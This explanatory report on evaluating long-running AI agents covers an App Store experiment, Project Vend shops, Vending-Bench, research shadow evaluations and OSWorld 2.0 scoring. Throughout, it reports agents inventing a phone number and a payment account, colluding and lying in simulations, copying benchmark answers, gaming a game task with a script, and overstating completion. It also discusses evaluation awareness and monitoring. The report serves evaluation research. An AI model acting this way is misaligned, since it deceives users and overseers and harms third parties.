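The app could be simple, because the researchers were more interested in the paperwork. To publish on the App Store, a developer has to obtain certificates that identify who made the app, put a privacy policy on a public web page, prepare screenshots, answer compliance questions and deal with Apple's reviewers. The run counted as a success if the app was published. The researchers also counted how often they had to help the agent, and separated unavoidable help from help that made up for its shortcomings.

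Two dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold. Both stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later without objections, so the run did not test how the agent would handle a rejection. The app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and the screenshot in its App Store listing has obvious formatting errors.

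Building and submitting the app cost about $25 of the $1,000 spent. Nearly all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. At OpenClaw's usual half-hour interval, the agent would have made a sixth as many checks. Partway through the wait, it began, unprompted, to delegate the checks to subagents and keep shorter daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

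The researchers stepped in five times. They attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules, such as a security prompt that blocks simulated clicks, or to infrastructure problems, such as a crash of OpenClaw. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details the team had given it earlier and asked for help. When a team member suggested reusing those details, the agent searched its memory briefly and never tried to sign in. It did find a stored access key, which let it keep checking the app's status.

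Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a failure of memory management rather than a lack of capability, which is fair because the agent recovered after one hint. But a user who left the agent alone for ten days would have come back to a stalled job, just as if the scaffold had crashed.

The agent made another mistake when Apple's form asked for a contact phone number. It entered a number reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed the logs. A test that checked only whether Apple published the app would have missed it.

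The researchers notified Apple's product security team four weeks before publishing their results because they were concerned about spam. A spammer would pay the set-up cost only once and could check for replies far less often, so each additional app might cost little more than the $25 spent on building and submitting this one.

### Telling the agent about the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. The CRUX team told its agent about the evaluation. They also said that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

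The team had a practical reason for this. Models increasingly detect tests by themselves, and because CRUX publishes its plans, a future agent might find a description of its own evaluation while browsing. The team also argued that awareness of being tested mainly threatens tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can hide bad behaviour while someone is watching, but knowing about a test doesn't give it the ability to publish an app.

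This argument holds for the main result but not for everything in the logs. An agent that expects to lose credit for asking questions has a reason to make up a phone number, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged this. They could test this by giving fresh copies of the agent the same form, half with the rule about requests for help and half without it.

By late 2026, leading models often suspected that they were being tested. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may not act differently because of it, but at this rate evaluators can hardly assume that good behaviour in an alignment test would continue outside it.

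### Claude as a shopkeeper

Project Vend lets a Claude model run a real business. Anthropic began it in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. Andon Labs has since opened its own shop.

| Shop | Model | What the agent had | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's San Francisco office, early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search, notes, a chat with customers, control of prices | Lost money |
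| Anthropic's offices in three cities, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Also a web browser, customer records, purchase costs, payment links and reminders | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, late 2025 | The set-ups from both office phases | $1,000 to start with | Gave away its stock and went broke |
| Street-level shop in San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000, a company card, a phone line, cameras and human staff | About $60,000 left in September |

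The first shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. Anthropic reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful items, but was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

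Customers could also talk Claudius into almost any discount. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes, an office craze, and selling them for less than it had paid.

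On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused this. Parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

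### Better tools and a lenient boss

The second phase used newer models and better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item, and a person still had to approve its purchases.

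Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks they shared so many weaknesses because both ran on the same model. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was more useful, partly because its job was separate from Claudius's.

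Some failures continued. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire the person who reported it as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When staff voted on a name for the new CEO agent, one voter convinced Claudius that an employee called Mihir had been elected CEO.

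By the end of the phase, the shop no longer lost money in most weeks. Kapoor and colleagues write that Anthropic advertised a profit every week, but Anthropic claims less and concedes that the shop could not reliably make money even on its most popular items. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the phase and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Andon Labs had reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

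Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters eventually persuaded it to give everything away. Anthropic had added no special defences against such manipulation, so the test does not show how well a shop with them would have done. But it does show that the profits in Anthropic's offices depended partly on customers having stopped trying to cheat the agent.

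### A shop with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco on a three-year lease and told an agent named Luna to make a profit. Luna chose the branding, stock and opening hours, and interviewed and hired the staff. Early reports describe familiar problems. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions scheduling mistakes and large, unnecessary orders. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that Luna paid two women $2 an hour less than a male colleague and attributed the difference to his greater retail experience.

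Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. This protects them from Luna's mistakes, but it also means that a person is responsible for the most serious decisions. According to headlines in August, Luna had dismissed an employee, but Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and issued warnings, but then lost track of the policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

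A co-founder of the company said that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. The forgotten policy resembles the lost login details in the app experiment. In both cases the information was still available, and the agent used it or found a substitute once a person prompted it.

By September, the shop had about $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were far below the cost of running the model. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called the AI, Luna, a decent manager. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

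The losses are weak evidence about what the strongest agents could do. New shops run by people often lose money in their first months too, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop with the same budget for comparison. Sonnet 4.6 was also well behind Anthropic's best models by then. The reminders and corrections are more informative, because they show which parts of the job still needed a person.

### The same business in simulation

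Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending-machine business, which it can restart as often as it likes. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for one simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and handling failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI says that even the top models reach only a small fraction of that.

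In a competitive version from August 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure can't be compared with scores from the solo version, where rivals' prices don't affect a model's income.

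Researchers can use the simulation to compare models and measure how often a behavior occurs, which they cannot do with a single shop. But a score in dollars can reward conduct that would get a real business into trouble. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In other Andon Labs simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, at about 43% to 95%, but the runs show that the behavior was not isolated.

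The real shops revealed different problems, such as onion contracts and a clerk who ignored an instruction because he didn't want to leave customers unattended. A simulation's designer is unlikely to have thought of these, but researchers can add such cases to a simulation after seeing them happen, and then measure how often a new model gets them wrong.

### Research with no answer key

Success is harder to judge in research than in publishing an app or running a shop, because part of the job is to recognise whether an answer is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a strong but unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't find the answer online,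 and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data in tables differ from the data a model was built for. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8, running on OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to powerful processors.

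The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

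The agents had abandoned their best ideas too early. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting a change in the data, mostly on artificial examples. When these failed, it concluded that no such method could work and wrote a paper arguing so. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

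Feedback didn't help much. The agents could ask a separate reviewing agent to assess their drafts, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started over with a different approach. They also left more than half of their model credits unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

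Kirgis and colleagues group these failures under poor judgment of what is publishable, uncreative responses to problems, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and a tendency to drift from instructions. They admit the labels are debatable, and some of their co-authors would describe the same behaviour differently.

The agents were more honest than many of those in the AI Village. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a paper more attractive. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five. This suggests that over-reporting is easier to control when an agent is explicitly told to check the work, though five cases are too few to estimate how often such checks would fail.

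To test whether the scaffold had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Many of its other failures were the same. The one clear improvement was that it found and used a real dataset in which the data had changed.

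The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A useful control would be to give a capable doctoral student the same question and the same six days, and have the same reviewers score the resulting paper. If that paper also scored 1 or 2, the deadline might explain much of the result. The researchers doubt that time was the problem, because the agents left much of their budget unused.

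The results also date from summer 2026 and do not cover the strongest models of the time. The researchers could not usefully test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They planned further runs with Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What one or two runs can establish

Like the AI Village's event in the park, the one successful app run can't show how often an agent would succeed. Failures are also hard to interpret. Before the research experiment, the median forecast among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance of an acceptable paper. If each paper had that chance, both would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

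For this reason, the logs are more informative than the outcomes. Two rejections are little evidence of anything, but two agents that both gave up their best ideas within hours, with most of their budget left, suggest a common weakness. Kapoor and colleagues recommend treating log analysis as a main result. Where money allows, they also suggest reporting success for a given budget, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for a large k. Pass@k would better show what an agent can do at its best, but a user who can run the job only once would still need to know how often a single attempt works.

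Log review is always incomplete, because a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens and reviewers may notice mainly the failures they expect. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could influence what they look for. Publishing the logs lets others check their reading, but it also makes the test harder to repeat, because a later agent with internet access could read how an earlier one solved the task. Evaluators can partly avoid this by using a new question each time, as shadow evaluations do, but then a higher score may only mean that the new question was easier.

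Following the recommendation to state exactly what a test measures would have prevented some arguments about the C compiler and Cursor's browser. Both projects impressed people who wanted to know whether agents could work productively for days, but disappointed people who wanted usable software. Users reported that the compiler failed on a standard beginner's program and that the browser's welcome page could hang. Both groups could be right because they were asking different questions.

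### Human help and live monitoring

Human help makes results hard to interpret unless evaluators record it. Kapoor and colleagues would allow people to remove incidental obstacles if they document when, why and how. Deciding what is incidental takes judgment. In the research experiment, people patched a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. The patch had little to do with research ability, but clear writing is part of a researcher's job.

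Evaluators could easily also report what would have happened without each intervention. The app agent would have stopped at Apple's security prompts, however well it had done the rest. Luna would presumably have kept an employee who was late for most shifts. Readers could then see both what the agent could do with help and how far it would have got alone.

Dry runs can reveal faults only in the parts of the task they include. The CRUX team's dry runs stopped before submission, so they were unlikely to reveal that the agent would invent a phone number for Apple's review form. The team's daily checks could not have prevented this either, because the agent went from an empty project to a submitted app in 45 minutes.

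Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend live monitoring, for example by a second agent that reads the first one's actions and flags anything unusual. They cite the AI Village's unsolicited emails as another case where this could have helped. Live monitoring became more urgent during 2026, when agents being tested reached or harmed systems outside their test environments.

To catch the false phone number, a monitor would have had to notice that the number appeared nowhere in the material the team had supplied. It would also have had to be able to hold the form until a person checked it, because an alert sent after submission would have reached the team after Apple had the number. Holding every form would slow the agent down and bring back much of the supervision it was supposed to replace. Evaluators could limit this by pausing only actions that affect outsiders or are hard to undo, such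 as submitting a form, sending an email or spending money. They would then need to measure how many harmful actions the monitor misses and how often it stops the agent unnecessarily.

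## OSWorld 2.0: hours-long desktop work and how it is scored

Nobody can rerun Luna's shop or the app experiment under the same conditions, because the customers, reviewers and websites will have changed. *OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark that XLANG Lab released in June 2026, also uses long tasks, but every run of a task starts with the same files, messages and account records. Its 108 tasks take place on a real desktop with 31 self-hosted websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank.

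The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. This figure is rough because the two people who timed each task gave only a range, such as "10–30 min". Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls (individual clicks, keystrokes or commands) per task, compared with about 30 steps in the first OSWorld. GPT-5.5, which tended to edit files with code, averaged about 150.

About two thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or websites. In ten tasks, messages that change the requirements arrive while the agent is working. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or contradictory and ask a simulated user about it. The simulated user is a model that answers only from facts prepared for that task.

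### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the agent has to claim back the cost of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. At the start, the reimbursement rules are open in a word processor, and the browser has tabs for email, the bank and the expense system. The receipts are somewhere in the inbox. The instruction doesn't include the claimant's employee number, but mentions that an earlier claim contains personal details.

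The agent in the paper's worked example began with the rules, which assign an account code to each kind of cost, and then went through the emails. The receipt for a four-night stay lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for a service fee and $247.38 for taxes, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. At step 139 it opened the earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre. At step 249 it filtered the bank records for travel and found two flights and two stays to match against the receipts. It then ran a script that assembled three supporting documents, filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and chose an approver. It submitted the claim at step 492 of a maximum 500.

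Once an agent stops, the grader compares the final state of the computer and websites with a list of checkpoints, each worth a set share of the points. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints, which the agent can meet in any order. The agent submitted this claim but scored 0.76 out of 1 because the locations for the daily allowances had small errors and a few images were missing from the attachments.

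The 0.76 is the partial score. The benchmark's main measure is full completion, which counts only tasks where the agent passed every checkpoint, so this run is scored as a failure, the same as a run in which the agent never opened the inbox. The partial score is more useful to a developer who wants to know how far the agent got, but full completion is closer to what matters to the claimant, because an accounts department might well send this claim back.

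### Launch results and failures

The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the repaired version of the first OSWorld.

GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the step limit was 150, 300 or 500. Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the four models compared, including GPT-5.5, completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which would take a person more than two and a half hours.

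Agents also earned less than 30% of the points on average on 44% of the tasks that people could finish in under half an hour. One of these tasks involves a hotel website with a pop-up that drifts around the screen. A person can simply close it, but an agent clicks where the close button appeared in its screenshot, and by then the button has moved.

The researchers describe five kinds of failure: agents reacted too late to a changing screen, missed information, misunderstood specialised files, didn't check their results, and forgot details they had found earlier.

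In one purchase-order task, a manager posts budget rules and later raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a late approval. In another task, an agent spent 202 steps rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The result looked right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored 0.35.

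Agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from mistakes or repairing them. In 75% to 83% of runs, depending on the model, the agent stopped or declared the task complete with important work unfinished, doubts unresolved or too little checking. These figures are based on labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people verified.

Agents sometimes noticed problems. While filling in a visa application, one agent found that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000. It stopped before signing and asked the user for a new certificate. When the new certificate arrived, the agent pointed out that it had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, and asked again.

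### What 62.6% and 73% measure

Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company Simular later reported 73% for its commercial agent, Sai. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists both as partial scores, so the matching figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not 20.6%.

The full-completion rates are much lower. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, did its own run of Sol and reports on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard a full-completion rate of 27.3% and a partial score of 62.7%. Simular reports that Sai fully completed 28.3% of the tasks. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called the 73% a "success rate" and concluded that the agent could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human intervention, when the correct share is a little over a quarter.

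Other benchmarks combine the two measures. TheAgentCompany, a set of tasks in a simulated software company that Xu, Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each task the score

*S* = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent earned every point and 0 if it did not. Suppose an expense claim is worth ten points, and the agent earns eight but forgets the two-point attachments. Full completion is 0, and the partial score as OSWorld 2.0 calculates it is 80%. TheAgentCompany's formula gives ½ × 0.8 + 0, or 40%. An unfinished task can never earn more than half the credit under this formula, so an agent cannot get a high average by nearly finishing everything.

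Applying the same formula to Sai's averages gives (73.0 + 28.25) ÷ 2, or about 51%. The headline score for the same runs could therefore be 28%, 51% or 73%.

The choice of measure can also change the gap between two results, or which one ranks higher. Sai's partial score is ten points above Sol's, but Sai fully completed only about one percentage point more of the tasks. On Snorkel's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 36.9% of tasks at its "high" effort setting and 33.3% at the next setting up, while its partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%. The two measures therefore rank the settings in opposite order, although the difference in full completion is about four tasks and could be chance.

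### The latest scores

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Run by the benchmark's creators, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's creators, June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Run by Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI on the tasks that work offline |
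| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Top entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, December 2026 |

The best full-completion rate has roughly doubled in under six months, but the true increase is less certain. The leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 with the same effort and tool settings, at 31.4% full completion and 68.3% partial credit, with no explanation for the difference. Neither full-completion rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 108, so neither can come from a single run of the complete set. The higher rate would match 43 tasks out of 97.

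Other scores are hard to compare because the conditions vary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on the August release of the benchmark, using only tasks that work without internet access. Steel.dev warns that this release also changed some tasks and their grading. Sol scored 65.7% in that report, three points more than at its launch, so a score can rise that much without a better model. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

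Neither Snorkel's leaderboard nor Steel.dev's list includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents available in December may score higher than 44.3%.

### How agents can score 98% on office work

In December 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's 52 office tasks. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so better models alone cannot explain the gap between scores on the two benchmarks.

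Both figures include partial credit. Artificial Analysis's grader checks the saved files item by item and gives credit for each, so the 98% is comparable to Astra's 72.6%, not to the 20.6% from June. Partial credit raises the office result very little, though, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks.

The office tasks differ from OSWorld 2.0 mainly in the work they require. Each supplies a short brief and the input files, and usually allows 120 turns. The agent has to read the page accurately and put the right content in the right place. It doesn't have to discover that an old expense claim contains an employee number, or keep checking a chat for a new budget. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make its tasks harder, including altering them until a model failed, but found no fair version that separated the top models on browser use. This suggests that few of these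 models' failures on OSWorld 2.0 now come from ordinary clicking and typing, although moving pop-ups and engineering drawings require other skills.

Artificial Analysis has also built a much harder test of office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work through projects that would last weeks, using thousands of chat messages, emails, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the contrast between this 3% and 98%, but no model met even half the criteria on 31 of the tasks. Models that could already operate a spreadsheet evidently struggled to find and combine scattered information.

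On the 52 office tasks, most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen. Two tasks that require following a drawn line accounted for most of the points the leading models lost. Across the seven models Artificial Analysis examined in detail, reading errors caused 48% to 100% of the lost points. Five models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

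Misreading may also help explain why the agents reported most of their flawed work as done. An agent that reads 85 as 35 will enter 35, look at the cell and find the number it expected. If it looks at the source image again, it may make the same mistake. A different kind of check, such as reading the original file with code, would be more likely to catch the error.

A user could therefore reasonably give an agent a short, well-specified spreadsheet job, but would still need to check any figures it copied from a chart. Checking an expense claim with evidence spread over five applications would take longer, because the user would also have to look for evidence the agent missed.

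### Scripts and model graders

Scripts assign nearly 90% of the points in OSWorld 2.0 by inspecting files, application settings and website records. A model assigns the rest by answering yes-or-no questions instead of choosing an overall mark, and it assigns no more than half the points in any task.

OSWorld 2.0 compared four candidate judges with human labels on 20 tasks. The chosen judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the human labels on 98.5% of the checkpoints, compared with 93% to 95% for the others. Judgments based on text were generally more reliable than those based on images. An occasional mistake has little effect on a partial score, but one checkpoint wrongly marked as failed makes a completed task count as a failure.

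Scripts can also score runs wrongly in this way. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 dealt properly with the missing money and submitted the application, but lost its remaining points because the script standardised the answers incorrectly. Across the benchmark, about 40% of runs by GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are labelled as having a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or grader recorded. The label also covers expired sessions and other technical faults, and a run with such a fault may have failed anyway, so the figure is not a rate of wrong verdicts. But the label is common enough to justify checking failed runs by hand.

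Dong and colleagues did such a check on five older benchmarks in July 2026 and found that 15.3% of recorded failures had the wrong verdict. Of the 150 runs they checked, 57 came from the first OSWorld. Eight of those 57 were valid solutions that the scripts rejected, and two came from broken tasks. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, five of 23 failures came from tasks that agents couldn't complete, for instance because of CAPTCHAs or search engines that no longer worked.

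The 15.3% depends partly on the reviewers' judgment. On the 104 runs that two models and two groups of people all reviewed, one model judged 7.7% of the grader's verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2% wrong. With screenshots, the two model reviewers identified 14 and 10 runs in which the grader had rejected good work, compared with 8 and 6 without them.

Most of the recorded failures were genuine, and they resembled those on OSWorld 2.0. Among 122 genuine failures, only 13.9% came from problems such as clicking the wrong control. The most common kind, at 29.5%, was repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results.

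Wrongly rejected work affects low scores most. If 10.7% of recorded failures are actually good work, as in the audit, a score of 20% should be about 29%, while a score of 80% should be about 82%. These corrections assume the same error rate at both levels and no undeserved passes. In practice, wrong verdicts may make up a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve, because better agents make fewer real mistakes but still can't complete broken tasks. If five tasks in 100 are impossible, an agent that completes all the others scores 95%, and all of its recorded failures come from the impossible tasks.

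Such defects are common in other benchmarks too. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the original OSWorld tasks by Xie and colleagues, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, and graders that were too strict or too lenient. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, which found that 28 tasks, roughly a third of the total, needed repair. The instructions and the grader didn't match in 57% of these, and something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed in 43%. OSWorld 2.0 hosts its own websites partly to avoid such outside changes.

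Automatic checkers can help find wrong verdicts. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a checker that explores the evidence before deciding whether a run succeeded. The checker disagreed with the official verdict on 81 of 814 recorded runs from three benchmarks, though disagreement alone does not show which verdict is wrong. In a separate test on OSWorld, the checker passed 28 runs that the official script had failed, and the script was at fault in about 18 of them.

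### Undeserved passes

An audit of recorded failures can't detect runs that passed without deserving to, so someone has to read the successful trajectories. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many agents on many benchmarks under common conditions, made this part of its method. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, who described the project in 2025, used language models to help search the logs of 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. They found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, instead of solving the task.

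A grader that compares only the final answer with a key will accept a copied answer. On a small benchmark, a few copied answers can change the ranking. Princeton HAL's AssistantBench page lists 33 tasks, with o3 at 38.8% and GPT-5 at 35.2% after one run each, a difference of little more than one task. The page offers the run logs for download, so other researchers can check how an agent got its answers.

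The inspection also found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. An average score would hide this problem, as it would an undeserved pass, since a wrong payment can cost a customer far more than an unfinished booking.

OSWorld 2.0 used adversarial tests and reviews of trial runs to look for loopholes before release, but some shortcuts remained. One task uses Chrome's built-in dinosaur game to test whether an agent can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score with a script it inserted into the page to read the pixels and press the keys, so the score doesn't measure the agent's own reactions. It also inflates GPT-5.5's average on the six moving-screen tasks, which is 57.8%, compared with 36.1% for Opus 4.7.

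A run can also earn its points while causing harm that the score doesn't count. In one task, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, along with a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 has eight safety checks for such side effects, but it reports the results separately and doesn't deduct points.

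Agents could copy answers here too. The creators have published the tasks and example runs, and agents can normally use the open web while they work. OpenAI's offline subset prevents agents from looking up answers online, but it also leaves out any task that needs the internet.

These examples don't show how often OSWorld 2.0 records an undeserved pass. Measuring that rate would take less work than auditing the failures of early agents, because there are fewer runs to review. An agent that fully completes 44.3% of the tasks has fewer than 50 recorded successes each time it goes through the benchmark. Reviewers could watch all of them, note any shortcuts or side effects, and publish a corrected score next to the original.

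## Running the same desktop task many times

A corrected score would still be an average, and an agent can get the same average twice without passing the same tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents handle individual parts of an interface, a GPT-5 mini agent passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass. To find out which tasks an agent can do dependably, evaluators have to run each task several times and count how often the agent passes it.

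### Two ways to count successes

Suppose evaluators run a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times. If they pick *k* of those runs at random, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeded, and pass^k is the chance that all of them did:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks. When *k* is 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate, *c* ÷ *n*.

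Here is an example with four tasks and three runs of each:

| Task | Successes | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The gap between 0.50 and 0.75 comes entirely from task C, which the agent can do but doesn't always do.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent ten times and keep a version that passes, so pass@10 is the relevant figure. It is less useful for an agent that pays invoices, because each attempt can send real money.

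Measuring pass^k requires repeated runs of each task, because raising the average success rate to the power *k* assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. When tasks differ in difficulty, this shortcut underestimates pass^k. In the example, it gives 0.67³, or about 0.30, when the true pass^3 is 0.50. Two agents can both average 50% and still have very different pass^10 scores. If one always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^10 is 50%. If the other has an even chance on every task, its pass^10 is about 0.1%. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k overestimates it when tasks differ in difficulty, giving 0.96 in the example instead of 0.75.

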